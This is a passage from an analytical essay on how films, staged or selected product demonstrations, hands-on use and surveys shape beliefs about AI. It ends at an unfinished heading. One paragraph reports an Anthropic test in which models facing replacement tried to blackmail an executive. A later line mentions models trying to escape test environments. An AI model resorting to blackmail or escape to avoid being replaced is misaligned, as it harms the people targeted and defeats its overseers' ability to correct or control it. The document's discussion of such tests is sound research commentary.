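Appel and colleagues emphasised an indirect effect. People with a clearer idea of the robots tended to feel that the robots fitted their values, and people who felt that were more willing to use one. Multiplying the three links gives the size of this path:

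indirect effect = 1.00 × 0.38 × 0.79 = 0.30

The experiment tested only the first link, because the researchers randomly assigned films but not values. The last link is also close to circular, because someone who says care robots fit their principles will probably say they would use one. If the path is real, something else must have offset part of its effect, and Appel and colleagues suggest that a clearer idea of a care robot may also put people off. The study had too few participants to rule out a real change in willingness in either direction. It does show that a film can give people a lasting picture of a technology without clearly changing whether they want it.

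Viewers also seem to treat fantastic stories with some caution. Appel and colleagues describe experiments by Rapp and others in which people used information from stories to answer questions about the real world, but did so less when the story had a fantastic setting. Still, *It's the End of the World and They Know It* (2018) reports three experiments in which dystopian stories made people more willing to justify radical political action, especially violence, but did not reduce their trust in politics.

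### People who find screen AI realistic

Surveys can include far more people than an experiment that shows a full-length film, but they can't easily separate the effect of films from existing differences between people who watch them and people who don't. Nader, Toprac and colleagues (2022) surveyed 1,222 Americans in spring 2020 for *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media*. People who said they got information about AI from entertainment were no more likely than others to think AI could take over the world.

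Beliefs about AI differed more between people who thought entertainment shows AI realistically and people who thought it does not. The percentages below come from the counts Nader and colleagues published. The last two rows leave out people who gave a neutral answer.

| Belief about real AI | Screen AI is realistic | Screen AI is unrealistic |
|---|---|---|
| It could take over the world | 24% | 19% |
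| It could replace human jobs | 54% | 69% |
| It could run surveillance on people | 45% | 59% |
| I could have an emotional relationship with it | 42% | 15% |
| I am optimistic about its future | 83% | 64% |

Nader and colleagues describe the relationship in the first row as significant (p = 0.005), but a five-point gap between groups of this size could easily be chance (p is about 0.19). Their test may also have counted people who were unsure whether screen AI is realistic. In the larger gaps, people who found screen AI realistic were more optimistic and less likely to mention job losses and surveillance, which doesn't look like fear caused by films.

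Films may have led these people to think about robot companions more than about surveillance. But people's beliefs could also affect how they see films, since someone who already thinks people could love an AI will find a film like *Her* more realistic. Science fiction fans probably also differ from other people in how much they like technology. In a 2022 survey by Paul Brewer and colleagues, people who watched more science fiction supported AI more, whereas Carpenter and Young's heavy viewers were more opposed to autonomous weapons.

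### Picturing a future without expecting it

In *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) studied what people can imagine separately from what they expect. They interviewed 60 students in Budapest, none of whom were studying science or technology, and asked them to describe a very bad and a very good future with AI and robots, however unlikely. In another part of the interview, they asked the students what they thought would happen.

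The students imagined bad futures easily, and many borrowed them from films. Fifty of the 60 brought up science fiction without being asked about it, although only 15 said they liked it. About a third used a film as shorthand, and one described the bad future as "Like the Matrix!" Another said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it." Seven of the eight who said science fiction had not influenced them had mentioned it unprompted, which is a reason to be careful with people's own accounts of where their fears come from.

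More than half of the students said the bad future was easier to talk about than the good one. They hoped that AI would cure diseases or improve schools but gave few details, and many described something close to the present with better household gadgets. Vicsek and Pinter call this difference an "imagination gap" and attribute it to a shortage of hopeful stories about AI. That may be right, and some students gave the same explanation. However, the interviews covered only AI and robots, so they can't show whether the students would have had the same difficulty describing a good future for anything else.

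Most of the 60 students did not expect the futures shown in the films, which suggests that people don't judge likelihood only by how easily they can picture something. They thought the films exaggerated real problems, and they typically put the worst outcomes 100 to 200 years away. They considered the modest good futures, with robots doing the housework, more achievable. But only six students called science fiction entirely unrealistic, and many expected milder versions of the problems it shows. Films may therefore influence which dangers people consider, even when people reject the plots.

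Half of the interviews took place in 2021–22, before ChatGPT, and half in 2024–25. In the first round, many students had used nothing more advanced than assistants like Siri, and films were often their main source of ideas about AI. In the second round, many had used ChatGPT or the image generator Midjourney, and students relied less on films and talked more about misinformation, job losses and unfair automated decisions. Students in the first round often assumed that AI would not make real art for the foreseeable future, but this assumption had largely disappeared by the second.

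After using AI, some students felt that it exposed the films' exaggerations, while others wondered what would come next if a chatbot could already converse so well. Many still struggled to imagine a future that was both good and very different. The two rounds involved different students, and AI was in the news much more by the second, so hands-on use may not explain all of the change.

### Inflated fear or easy dismissal

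There is better evidence that fiction changes what people can picture than that it changes what they think is likely. *Robot and Frank* gave viewers a clearer idea of care robots, and the Budapest students used films to describe futures that most of them did not expect. None of these studies of AI and fiction randomly assigned people to watch a frightening film and then asked how likely an AI catastrophe was.

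In Carpenter and Young's experiment, neither the label nor the reminder of films made the public as a whole more opposed to autonomous weapons. This is the best evidence against the usual complaint about "Terminator" imagery, that it inflates fear. The imagery may still inflate fear among devoted fans, or through years of viewing that a short experiment can't reproduce.

The opposite complaint is that the imagery makes real concerns easy to dismiss, because any warning about AI sounds like a film plot. Vicsek and Pinter raise this possibility but did not test it. Some of their students' answers fit it. Some students placed film-like dangers a century or more away, and a few had become more positive about AI because they found the films so negative. Vicsek and Pinter also worry that dramatic, distant dangers distract people from present ones such as biased algorithms. Their interviews are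 weak evidence for this, because they asked about very bad futures 50 to 100 years away, which invites dramatic answers. Hoes and Gilardi measured concern about present harms directly in experiments and found no such distraction.

Researchers could use one experiment to test whether science fiction imagery inflates fear of AI or makes warnings easy to dismiss. They would give all participants the same report of a real AI failure, add a comparison to *The Terminator* for half of them, and then ask everyone how likely a more serious failure is. The comparison should raise the estimates in the first case and lower them in the second. The two effects could cancel out in the average, so the researchers would also need to ask participants beforehand how realistic they find such films.

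## Staged and selected AI demonstrations

Viewers know that *The Terminator* is fiction. A company's video of its own product is supposed to be evidence, but how much it proves depends on how the company made it. A demonstration can mislead in four ways, and many combine several of them:

- staging, in which the company prepares the setting or the system so that it can do something there that it can't do elsewhere;
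- editing, in which the finished video changes the speed or nature of what happened;
- hidden human operation, in which a person does work that viewers credit to the machine;
- selection, in which the company shows a real success and leaves out the failures.

### Tesla's self-driving video

In 2016 Tesla released a video of one of its cars apparently driving itself through California. As Fortune (2023) describes it, the car handled side streets, a highway and a parking lot flawlessly, and the man in the driver's seat never took the wheel. According to the video's opening text, he was there only for legal reasons.

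In a lawsuit over a fatal crash, Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's director of Autopilot software, testified about how the company had made the video. According to Claims Journal's *Tesla Video Promoting Self-Driving Was Staged, Engineer Testifies* (2023), Tesla had mapped the route in 3D beforehand, and drivers had to take over during test runs. One car hit a fence during an attempt to show it parking with nobody inside. The video therefore showed selected footage of a staged drive.

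Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, dictated the video's opening text himself, according to emails described in The Star's *Musk oversaw video that exaggerated Tesla's self-driving capabilities* (2023). Hunter's *Musk's role in controversial Tesla Autopilot video exposed* (2023) reports that Musk also told engineers it was "fine to hardcode" some of the drive because a later software update would replace that code.

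The video's opening text described the car in the present tense, though Elluswamy defended the video by saying Tesla meant to show "what was possible to build into the system", not what customers could already buy. The video was also a poor guide to the near future, because Tesla was still telling customers to keep their hands on the wheel in January 2023.

### Google's Gemini video

In December 2023 Google introduced its Gemini model with a video in which the AI seemed to watch a person's hands and chat about what it saw. TechCrunch reported that the video got a million views in about a day. In one scene, someone silently makes a few hand gestures and Gemini quickly recognises rock, paper, scissors. Google had actually shown Gemini still images of all three gestures together and typed a question hinting that it was a game. In another scene, Gemini corrects the order of drawings of the Sun,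 Saturn and Earth. Google had typed an instruction to consider their distance from the Sun, but the video left that out.

Robison (2023) reports in *Google VP Sissie Hsiao* that Hsiao, a Google vice president, called the Gemini video "completely real". She said the prompts and responses were real and Google had only shortened parts of the video. That defends Gemini's answers, but the video didn't show the questions as Google had asked them. Oriol Vinyals of Google DeepMind said the video illustrated what products built with Gemini "could look like". He showed that Gemini could order the planets without the hint about distance, though the prompt still called it an expert on planets.

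Google's video opened with a disclosure that sequences had been shortened, according to the law firm Kelley Drye. Viewers had to click "more" in the description to find a link to a fuller explanation. The National Advertising Division, an American advertising watchdog, later opened an inquiry. In September 2024 Google agreed to remove the video from search results, though people could still watch it alongside the explanation. The watchdog never ruled on whether the video was misleading, according to BBB National Programs' *Following National Advertising Division Inquiry, Google Voluntarily Unlists Video* (2024). In 2025 Google added a feature to its Gemini app that lets users talk live about what their phone's camera shows, so the video was a better forecast than Tesla's.

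### Robots with people behind them

At a 2024 event, Tesla's Optimus humanoid robots served drinks and played rock, paper, scissors with guests. *Tesla promotes Optimus as its next big breakthrough* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports that people were apparently controlling some of them remotely, which Tesla had not advertised. However, a voice from at least one robot said, "Today, I'm assisted by a human".

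In December 2025 an Optimus robot handing out water in Miami knocked over some bottles, raised both hands to its head and fell backwards. People online thought the gesture looked like an operator taking off a virtual reality headset. Nobody has confirmed this, and Tesla did not immediately reply to Quiroz-Gutierrez. In October Musk had said that the robot's movements in a martial arts video were "AI, not tele-operated". The fall is much weaker evidence of a hidden operator than the 2024 event, which gave people a reason to be suspicious. Tangermann wrote in *Google DeepMind Partner Posts Video of Fake Humanoid Robot* that Tesla was still struggling in mid-2026 to launch a production-ready version of the robot.

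Tangermann reports that in June 2026 Qualia, a small robotics software company, posted a video of a sleek humanoid washing dishes. The caption said that the company made robots work "on the floor, not in a demo". When viewers asked questions, founder Fabian Kerj replied that the humanoid was "not a real robot" and that Qualia built training infrastructure, not hardware. He added, "Got your attention tho". The humanoid was a person in a suit, according to Spider's Web's *Pokazali "robota" przyszłości. Bardzo szybko musieli się tłumaczyć* (2026).

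Remote control is common in robot shows, and viewers often can't tell. Qué!'s *Los robots humanoides de IFA 2026 impresionan* (2026) reports that people with controllers were operating nearly all the boxing and dancing humanoids that went viral from the IFA technology fair that September. Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026) looked at ten videos from robot makers. Three, all from the company Figure, came with a statement that the robot was acting autonomously, one had a partial label, and five had none. The site did not check the tenth. Without a label, viewers have to guess whether a person was controlling the robot. Similar doubts arose about posts on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

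### Devin and the freelance job

In March 2024 the startup Cognition launched Devin, an AI software engineer, with a video of it apparently completing a job from the freelance site Upwork. According to The Information, people on X and Reddit declared that software engineering was dead as a career. In April a developer, Carl Brown, posted a rebuttal pointing out that Devin hadn't done what the client asked for and had probably created some of the bugs it fixed. ITPro reports that Brown did the job himself in 36 minutes, while Devin spent six hours on it and failed.

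Researchers at the company Answer.AI later tried Devin for a month. In *Thoughts On A Month With Devin* (2025), they report 14 failures, 3 successes and 3 inconclusive results on 20 tasks. Two of the successes came early, so the team was puzzled when Devin then struggled with tasks that seemed simpler. An unedited video of either early success would have been accurate but would have misled viewers about Devin's reliability.

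Devin improved a great deal. In its 2025 review of Devin, Cognition said that hundreds of thousands of the tool's code changes had been accepted into projects, and that it excelled at clearly specified tasks that would take a junior engineer four to eight hours. According to Cognition, by 2026 Devin could split a large task among several copies of itself. The count of accepted changes omits those that failed, but it is much better evidence of usefulness than one video.

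Brown was right about the video, but anyone who took his rebuttal as proof that AI would not soon be able to do such work was wrong. Viewers who learn that a demonstration is worthless should return to roughly what they believed before they saw it. They may also have reason to trust the company less, but they have learned little about what the technology will be able to do in a few years.

### The best of 30 attempts

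Selection can make a weak system look good even when every frame of the video is genuine. If a system succeeds with probability p on each attempt and makes n independent attempts, then:

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A system that succeeds one time in ten has about a 96% chance (1 − 0.9³⁰) of producing at least one success to film in 30 attempts.

Suppose a robot is either good and succeeds at a task nine times in ten, or weak and succeeds one time in ten. A viewer thinks there is a 20% chance that it is good. The company will release a video if any attempt succeeds. The table uses Bayes' rule to update the viewer's belief after the video appears.

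| Attempts | Chance that a weak robot succeeds at least once | Likelihood ratio | Belief that the robot is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 9 | 69% |
| 3 | 27% | 3.7 | 48% |
| 10 | 65% | 1.5 | 28% |
| 30 | 96% | 1.04 | 21% |

A video justifies a large update if it shows the only attempt, but almost none if it shows the best of 30. Companies rarely disclose how many attempts they made, so viewers have to guess. A viewer who thinks one attempt and 30 attempts are equally likely should end up at 31%.

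Real attempts are not fully independent, because engineers fix faults between takes and the same fault can ruin every take. A company can also select among tasks. If a robot can do only one household chore in ten, a company that tries 30 chores will probably find one to film, and the robot may do that chore perfectly every time.

Selection matters less when the claim is only that something is possible. One correct proof settles an open mathematical problem, even if the AI produced a thousand bad proofs first. But a self-driving car has to be reliable, and one that completes only one trip in ten without a crash is useless.

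### What a viewer would need to know

To judge a demonstration, a viewer needs to know how many attempts the company made, who chose the task, whether the system had practised it in the same place, and how much people helped. Ars Technica's *The skeptic's guide to humanoid robots going viral on the Internet* also recommends checking the playback speed, because companies sometimes run robot videos at two or four times normal speed.

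Even a viewer who knows that a demonstration was staged or selected learns mainly about one task. Sergey Levine, a co-founder of the robotics company Physical Intelligence, told Ars Technica that a backflip in one staged demonstration is much easier than pouring wine from any bottle into any glass anywhere. He said that measuring what a robot can do takes large-scale tests in real environments. Jonathan Hurst, a co-founder of Agility Robotics, said people assume that a humanoid that can dance can do everything else a human dancer can, and that many startups exploit this to raise money. The companies they co-founded compete for the same investors, but their point that skill at one task doesn't imply skill at others doesn't depend on trusting them.

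It also helps to ask whether a much simpler system would have produced the same result. In 2023 a paper went viral for finding what looked like a map of the world inside a language model. Altmeyer, Demetriou and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, recovered a rough world map from a small, untrained neural network. The comparison is not quite fair, because they gave their network noisy coordinates for each place, while the language model got only place names. But it shows that finding such a map is weaker evidence of understanding than it seems.

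### Widely shared failures

Selection can also make AI look weaker than it is. A system that fails 1% of the time has a 95% chance of failing at least once in 300 attempts. If a million people each try it once, about 10,000 will see a failure they can post, and the funniest failures will spread furthest. AI systems became well known for miscounting the letters in common words when they could already summarise huge amounts of text and speak dozens of languages.

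*The Robots Beat Usain Bolt, Then Met Their Match* (Gil, 2026) reports that two robots at the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing in August 2026 ran the 100 metres faster than Usain Bolt's world record. But robots there also struggled to pick up beans with tweezers, and one left the track on a stretcher after a crash. Someone who saw only the sprint and someone who saw only the crash could form opposite views of robotics, both based on real footage.

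Researchers who study dangerous behaviour also choose what to show. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave AI models access to a fictional company's emails, which showed that an executive was about to replace them and was having an affair. Many of the models tried to blackmail the executive. Critics called the scenario contrived because it put the compromising information in plain view and left the models few other ways to avoid being replaced. The researchers had acknowledged these limits and said they knew of no such behaviour in real use. They argued that tests like this can reveal a danger before it causes harm.

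The experiment is good evidence that these models can choose blackmail, since one clear case is enough to show this, but we can learn little from it about how often they would do so in an ordinary office. Readers who remember the blackmail but forget the set-up could easily overestimate how common it would be.

### What people infer from one success or failure

The demonstration cases show that companies gave people misleading evidence, but they don't measure how much anyone's beliefs changed or whether the corrections reversed the change. TechCrunch's writer admitted that the Gemini video had shaken his scepticism before he learned how Google made it. In *The truth about Google's amazing new demo*, Marcus says that friends and colleagues got very excited, while he, a longtime critic of AI hype, didn't watch to the end. View counts and anecdotes like these can't show what the typical viewer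 concluded, but experiments have tested how people generalise from single examples.

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, asked people how likely an AI model was to answer a question correctly, then showed them how it had answered a different question and let them revise their estimate. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't revise. The researchers therefore concentrated on pairs that were likely to prompt a revision, collected 18,972 responses in total, and trained a model to predict when people would revise. That model predicted a revision 46% of the time after a wrong answer and 32% of the time after a right one.

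Reacting more often to errors is not necessarily a bias, since a mistake is more surprising to someone who expects the AI to be right. An error on an easy question is also a bad sign for harder ones, while a correct answer is only weak evidence that the AI can handle them.

Vafa and colleagues also compared the predicted beliefs with how eight AI models performed. The beliefs fitted GPT-4 best for a user willing to rely on a model that is more likely right than wrong, but worst for a cautious user who needs to be 99% sure. The researchers took the second result as a sign that larger models can inspire false confidence. That result is fragile because GPT-4 scored 0.379 on a scale from 0 to 1, only slightly below the other models' scores of 0.381 to 0.392. The comparison also relies on predicted beliefs and on models that are now old.

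People seem to use human abilities as a guide to AI. In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) found that people treat an AI's failure at tasks humans find easy, or its success at tasks humans find hard, as strong evidence about its overall ability. This inference works for people, since someone who can prove theorems can usually count letters, but it can lead users to reject a useful AI system. In a field experiment described in Marginal Revolution's *How badly do humans misjudge AIs?* (2024), parents lost more trust in an AI adviser after unhelpful answers that were unlike what a person would say than after equally unhelpful answers that were closer to what they expected.

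*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expect an AI's abilities to be correlated, even after seeing evidence to the contrary. This expectation would make any single demonstration, whether a success or a failure, more persuasive than it should be.

A newer experiment found less evidence of this. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 Americans an AI tool's results on ten diagram-drawing tasks, with one, three or five errors. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a 50-cent reward for each success. Average bids were 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. Bids averaged 23 cents when the errors were on the simplest diagrams and 25 when they were on the most complex, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.16).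 But the diagrams had only three to seven boxes, so they differed in difficulty much less than counting letters and proving theorems do.

The bids also suggest that people can underreact to a fair sample. If participants had expected the tool to keep succeeding at the rate they had seen, the chance to use it would have been worth 45, 35 and 25 cents on average. That value falls by 20 cents from one error to five, but the bids fell by only 6 cents. Some of this caution was reasonable, because ten results are a small sample and participants had to write their own instructions for the tool.

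An AI's moral failures may affect how people judge other AIs more than its technical failures do. *The AI Double Standard* (2024) found that one AI's immoral act made people judge AIs in general more harshly, while one person's immoral act did not affect how they judged humans in general. People know many humans but may know of few AI systems, so they could more easily come to judge all AIs by a single case. A better reason to generalise is that many AI products run on the same few models and can share the same fault.

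## What using AI tools teaches people about them

Companies choose what goes into their demonstrations, and editors choose which failures reach the news. People who use an AI tool themselves see ordinary, unselected results, which should correct some of the impressions left by demonstrations and news stories. But each person sees only a small sample of results, from whatever tasks they happened to try, and small samples mislead people about rare events.

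### Failures that most users never see

The "description–experience gap" is the difference between the choices people make when told the odds and the choices they make when they learn the odds by trial. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004) demonstrated it in *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*. In one problem, people could lose 3 points for certain or take a 10% chance of losing 32. Of those who read these odds, 64% took the certain loss. Among others, who learned by drawing from two decks of cards as often as they liked, 28% took the certain loss. The rest gambled, as if the large loss were less likely than it was.

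People typically drew only about 15 cards in total before choosing. Someone who draws seven cards from the risky deck has a 48% chance of never seeing the large loss. Hertwig and colleagues found that people also gave extra weight to their latest draws, a recency effect. Fox and Hadar replied in 2006 that small samples explained most of the gap, because people's choices fitted the cards they had seen. If so, people reason fairly well from their samples, and their errors come mainly from drawing too few cards.

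The same arithmetic applies to AI tools. Suppose a tool makes a serious mistake once in 200 uses, and a person uses it 50 times:

chance of never seeing the mistake = (1 − 1/200)⁵⁰ = 78%

If an AI tool makes a certain mistake in 1 of every 200 uses on average, and 1,000 people each use it 50 times, about 780 of them will never see the mistake. The other 220 will see it at least once in 50 uses, which is at least four times the true rate. Most users will therefore think the tool is safer than it is, while a minority will think it is much less safe than it is. A person would need about 600 uses to have a 95% chance of seeing the mistake at least once.

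Under Bayes' rule, 50 uses of a tool should not much change a user's estimate of how often it makes serious mistakes, whether they see one or none. Suppose a user starts out believing the true rate, 0.5%, as firmly as if they had already seen one serious mistake in 200 uses. After 50 clean uses, their estimate should fall to 1/250, or 0.4%. After 50 uses with one serious mistake, it should rise to 2/250, or 0.8%. A user who concludes from 50 clean uses that the tool doesn't make serious mistakes has lowered their estimate far more than the evidence supports.

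The card players saw the result of every card, but a chatbot's invented reference looks like a real one until someone checks it. Users who don't check will count some failures as successes, however much they use the tool. But someone who has read only about disasters doesn't know how often routine uses go well, and a few weeks with the tool will give them some examples.

### Half an hour with ChatGPT

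The best evidence on how use changes opinions comes from a British experiment in July 2023. In *Rage Against the Machine?*, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) gave 1,041 working-age adults three tasks. They encouraged 504 of them, chosen at random, to use ChatGPT and told the other 537 not to. The participants improved an email about a workplace dispute, judged which of two opposing texts was more persuasive, and answered questions about a difficult passage. The survey typically took 28 minutes, and the questions about AI came straight after the tasks.

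The researchers had predicted that using ChatGPT would make people more afraid for their jobs and more negative about AI. Instead, the ChatGPT group was 5 to 8 percentage points more likely to expect benefits from AI, both for people like themselves and in general. It was 7 to 10 points less likely to say that AI seriously threatens humanity or that the government should limit some uses of it. Average fear of job loss did not change.

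That average combines different results for men and women. Among people who did the tasks without ChatGPT, 13% of women and 8% of men feared losing their job to someone with better technological skills. In the ChatGPT group, 7% of women and 10% of men did.

People who had used ChatGPT supported government retraining programmes more strongly and placed themselves further to the political left. Haslberger and colleagues suggest that these users expected to gain from AI themselves but worried about other workers. The researchers proposed this explanation after registering their predictions, so it needs a separate test.

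The drop in concern about humanity is hard to justify as an update. ChatGPT would probably be good at improving an email whether or not later systems turn out to be dangerous, so the likelihood ratio should be close to one. If anything, a tool that works well is evidence that AI is powerful. Headlines may have led participants to expect something stranger and more capable, but disappointment is unlikely to explain much of the change, because the vast majority of those who used ChatGPT rated it as useful. A pleasant experience with one tool seems to have influenced their answers to a question it had little bearing on.

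The researchers also chose tasks that would show what generative AI can do, so the session was partly a demonstration, although participants typed the questions themselves. Everyone in the study already had a ChatGPT account, because the researchers could not build the tool into the survey, but 23% said they never used it and only 30% used it weekly. The effect on complete newcomers could be larger. The tools of 2023 were also far weaker than current ones, so half an hour with a 2026 system might not reassure people in the same way.

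### Before and after ChatGPT in Denmark

A Danish study covered a much longer period but did not assign anyone to use AI. In the spring of 2022, before ChatGPT existed, researchers asked people whether the benefits of AI in healthcare outweighed the risks. In 2024 they asked the same people again, and also asked whether they had used ChatGPT. Of the 5,899 people in the analysis, 1,195 had tried it, and only 155 used it often.

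Simply comparing users with non-users would be misleading, because much of the difference in their opinions existed before anyone had used ChatGPT. In the first survey, before ChatGPT came out, 62% of the people who went on to use it thought the benefits were greater, compared with 35% of those who didn't.

The researchers therefore compared people who had given the same answer in 2022. Among those who were unsure at first, 29% of later users came to see mainly benefits, compared with 14% of non-users. After the researchers adjusted for age, sex, education and diabetes, and weighted the sample to match the wider population, users' odds of moving to "benefits" rather than staying unsure were 3.2 times those of non-users (95% confidence interval 2.3 to 4.4). Among people who already had an opinion, there was no clear sign that use made them more positive or more negative, but users were less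 likely than non-users to become unsure.

Using AI tools may therefore lead people to form an opinion more often than it changes one they already hold. Without the weighting, unsure people who tried ChatGPT were also more likely to decide that the risks were greater (odds 2.4 times as high), so the evidence that they formed an opinion is stronger than the evidence about which opinion they formed. Use also did not stop opinion in the whole group from becoming less favorable. The share who saw mainly benefits fell from 40% to 35%, and the share who saw mainly risks doubled from 3.3% to 6.7%.

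Dropout makes these results harder to generalise. The researchers had invited 90,854 people to a health survey. Only 12,755 agreed to further contact, and 5,934 of those answered both times. About half of the final group had diabetes, because the original survey had deliberately recruited people with the disease, and even the ChatGPT users were 61 years old on average. Something else, such as a news story, might have made people curious about AI and led them both to try ChatGPT and to warm to AI in hospitals. Most of the ChatGPT users had presumably asked it everyday questions, which reveals little about how well AI reads a scan.

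### Developers who thought AI had made them faster

Neither study could check whether using AI tools made people's beliefs about them more accurate. METR checked this in a trial of AI coding tools between February and June 2025. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 tasks from open-source projects they already worked on, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. The developers took 19% longer when they could use it.

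Before starting, the participants predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%. After months of direct experience, their estimate had barely changed. They thought AI had cut their time by 20%, when it had actually increased it by about 20%.

Availability is one possible explanation. A developer may remember a bug that AI fixed in a minute more easily than the many short waits and corrections. But METR did not test what the developers remembered. Working with AI may also feel less tiring, and developers could mistake less effort for less time. Or they may have kept their initial belief, since few people time themselves with and without a tool.

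The slowdown finding is now out of date. METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. The table shows how allowing AI changed task completion times.

| Experiment | Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
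| Late 2025, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both later estimates point to a speedup, but both intervals include zero. METR thinks the estimates understate the speedup. Some developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half of their tasks without AI, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. One compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which made it easier to refuse. Developers who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to say how long any one task had taken.

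The people and tasks missing from METR's late 2025 experiment were probably those that AI helped most. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and found some support for this. AI cut the time tasks took by 6% across the whole sample, but by 12% on tasks that developers had predicted it would shorten substantially. The developers seem to have learned something about where AI helps, even if they misjudged how much.

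Self-reports have since become more positive. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and the typical respondent said AI let them work three times as fast. Respondents gave lower estimates of how much more valuable their work had become, with medians between 1.4 and 2 times. The two measures can differ because people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped, such as building an attractive dashboard that the project doesn't need.

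People who used AI more reported larger gains, while METR's staff reported the smallest of any group. The staff knew about the earlier trial, which may have made them more accurate or merely more cautious. METR looked closely at seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could examine the work of two, and judged that both had overstated the gain. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, so enthusiasts may be overrepresented.

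### Anthropic's staff and the public

*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports an Anthropic survey that put mostly the same questions to American adults and the company's own staff in August 2026. The two groups largely agreed on which tasks AI can already do as well as a skilled professional, but they had very different expectations for 2030. This is nearly the opposite of what we would expect if using AI mainly taught people what it can do, because heavy users and everyone else would then disagree most about the present.

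| Answer | US adults | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| AI will be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| AI will be able to do at least 80% of my current work by 2030 (workers) | 5% | over half |
| With AI, a task takes a quarter of the time or less (people who use AI at work) | 26% | 59% |

The last row is about the present, so the agreement is limited. Staff and the public had similar views of what AI can do in general, but staff reported much larger savings in their own work. METR's results are a reason to be cautious about those reports.

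According to a Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (Park, 2026), the 10,980 American adults came from an opt-in online panel and the 1,334 staff came from an internal poll. The public could answer "don't know", and 12% to 21% did, depending on the question. The analysis excluded those answers. Counting them as not predicting a Nobel-level discovery would lower the public's 39% to between 31% and 34%. When the polling company repeated the survey with 7,613 people in September, the figure excluding "don't know" answers had risen to 44%.

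Sacher and colleagues think the two groups have had different experiences of AI. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own job also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. That makes it less likely that staff simply have a different theory of how the economy works. Their working lives are unusual. By August, AI agents at Anthropic were working six hours for every hour worked by an employee, according to Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*. Staff have also closely watched one model replace another. Someone who has seen a tool fail at a task in January and succeed in June has learned something about how fast the tools are changing, which a person who tries it once can't observe.

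Self-selection could produce the same gap without any learning. Anthropic's founders built the company around the belief that AI could become powerful enough to end humanity, and people who thought this absurd were unlikely to apply. Staff also have a financial interest in rapid progress. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes a workforce that includes "true believers" and "IPO hopefuls", who hope to profit when the company sells shares to the public. People more easily believe forecasts that would make them rich, so this interest could bias employees' answers even in an anonymous poll, where they gain nothing by exaggerating.

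The type of work also matters. Many staff write software, which AI does unusually well, so "80% of my current work" is a different question for them than for a nurse or a roofer. Job type can't explain the gap on the question about Nobel-level discoveries, which isn't about the respondent's own work.

Similar disagreement exists beyond one company. Stanford HAI (2026) reports wide gaps between AI experts and the public over employment, the economy and healthcare. Anthropic's shares are therefore a less complete explanation, although many other experts also chose the field because they believed in it and earn their living from it. A company could separate learning from selection by surveying new employees before their first day and again a year later, and comparing them with applicants who took jobs elsewhere.

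None of these explanations shows which group is right. Staff could be biased and still be more accurate, since nearly everyone whose predictions Todd scored expected AI to advance more slowly than it did.

### Whether only heavy users are entitled to a view

Enthusiasts often tell critics that using the latest tools every day would change their minds. *We're living in an AI twilight zone* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) describes a similar divide between the modest help most people get from AI and the severe harm feared by many who build it or use it most obsessively.

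The enthusiasts are partly right about current abilities. Someone who tried a free chatbot in 2023 and gave up has evidence about a product that no longer exists. Someone who uses AI 20 times a day will use it about 600 times in a month, and will probably have seen a failure that occurs once in 200 uses. Heavy users also try harder tasks, and TFD's result suggests that they can tell to some extent which tasks suit the tool.

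The developers in METR's first trial were experienced professionals working on their own projects, yet they were wrong about whether AI sped them up or slowed them down. METR got a better answer by randomly assigning when they could use AI and timing their work. Similarly, frequent flyers know a lot about airports but nothing special about the chance of a crash, which anyone can look up. No amount of coding with AI will show a user how often a model would try to escape from a test environment, or what would happen if one succeeded.

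Heavy users don't agree about the consequences either. *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (Anthropic, 2026) found that the Claude users who reported the largest speedups were more worried about losing their jobs. In Anthropic's June 2026 report, the users who handed over the most work to AI expected it to take on more of their tasks, but were the most optimistic about their work. People can also like a tool and fear its effects. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) found that most American chatbot users described generally good experiences, while 69% of adults thought AI would weaken bonds between people. Some worry came from use itself, since 39% of users felt they were growing too dependent on chatbots for answers.

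How much unemployment to accept and who should pay for retraining are partly questions of values, and using AI gives nobody a greater right to answer them. Letting only heavy users speak would also leave out many of the people AI affects. For *What 81,000 people want from AI*, Anthropic invited its users to describe their hopes and fears. One respondent was a technical support specialist whose employer had laid them off to replace them with an AI system. Someone who lost the same job but had never opened a Claude account would not have been invited.

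## AI forecasts before and after major model releases

Forecasters attach dates and probabilities to defined events and revise them in public, so their records show how far beliefs moved and when. Several records of AI forecasts jump sharply around the release of an impressive model. These jumps can reflect justified learning or overreaction. They can also appear even when nobody has changed their mind, because new forecasters have joined or because a website gives the newest forecasts more weight.

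### From 2057 to 2031 in about a year

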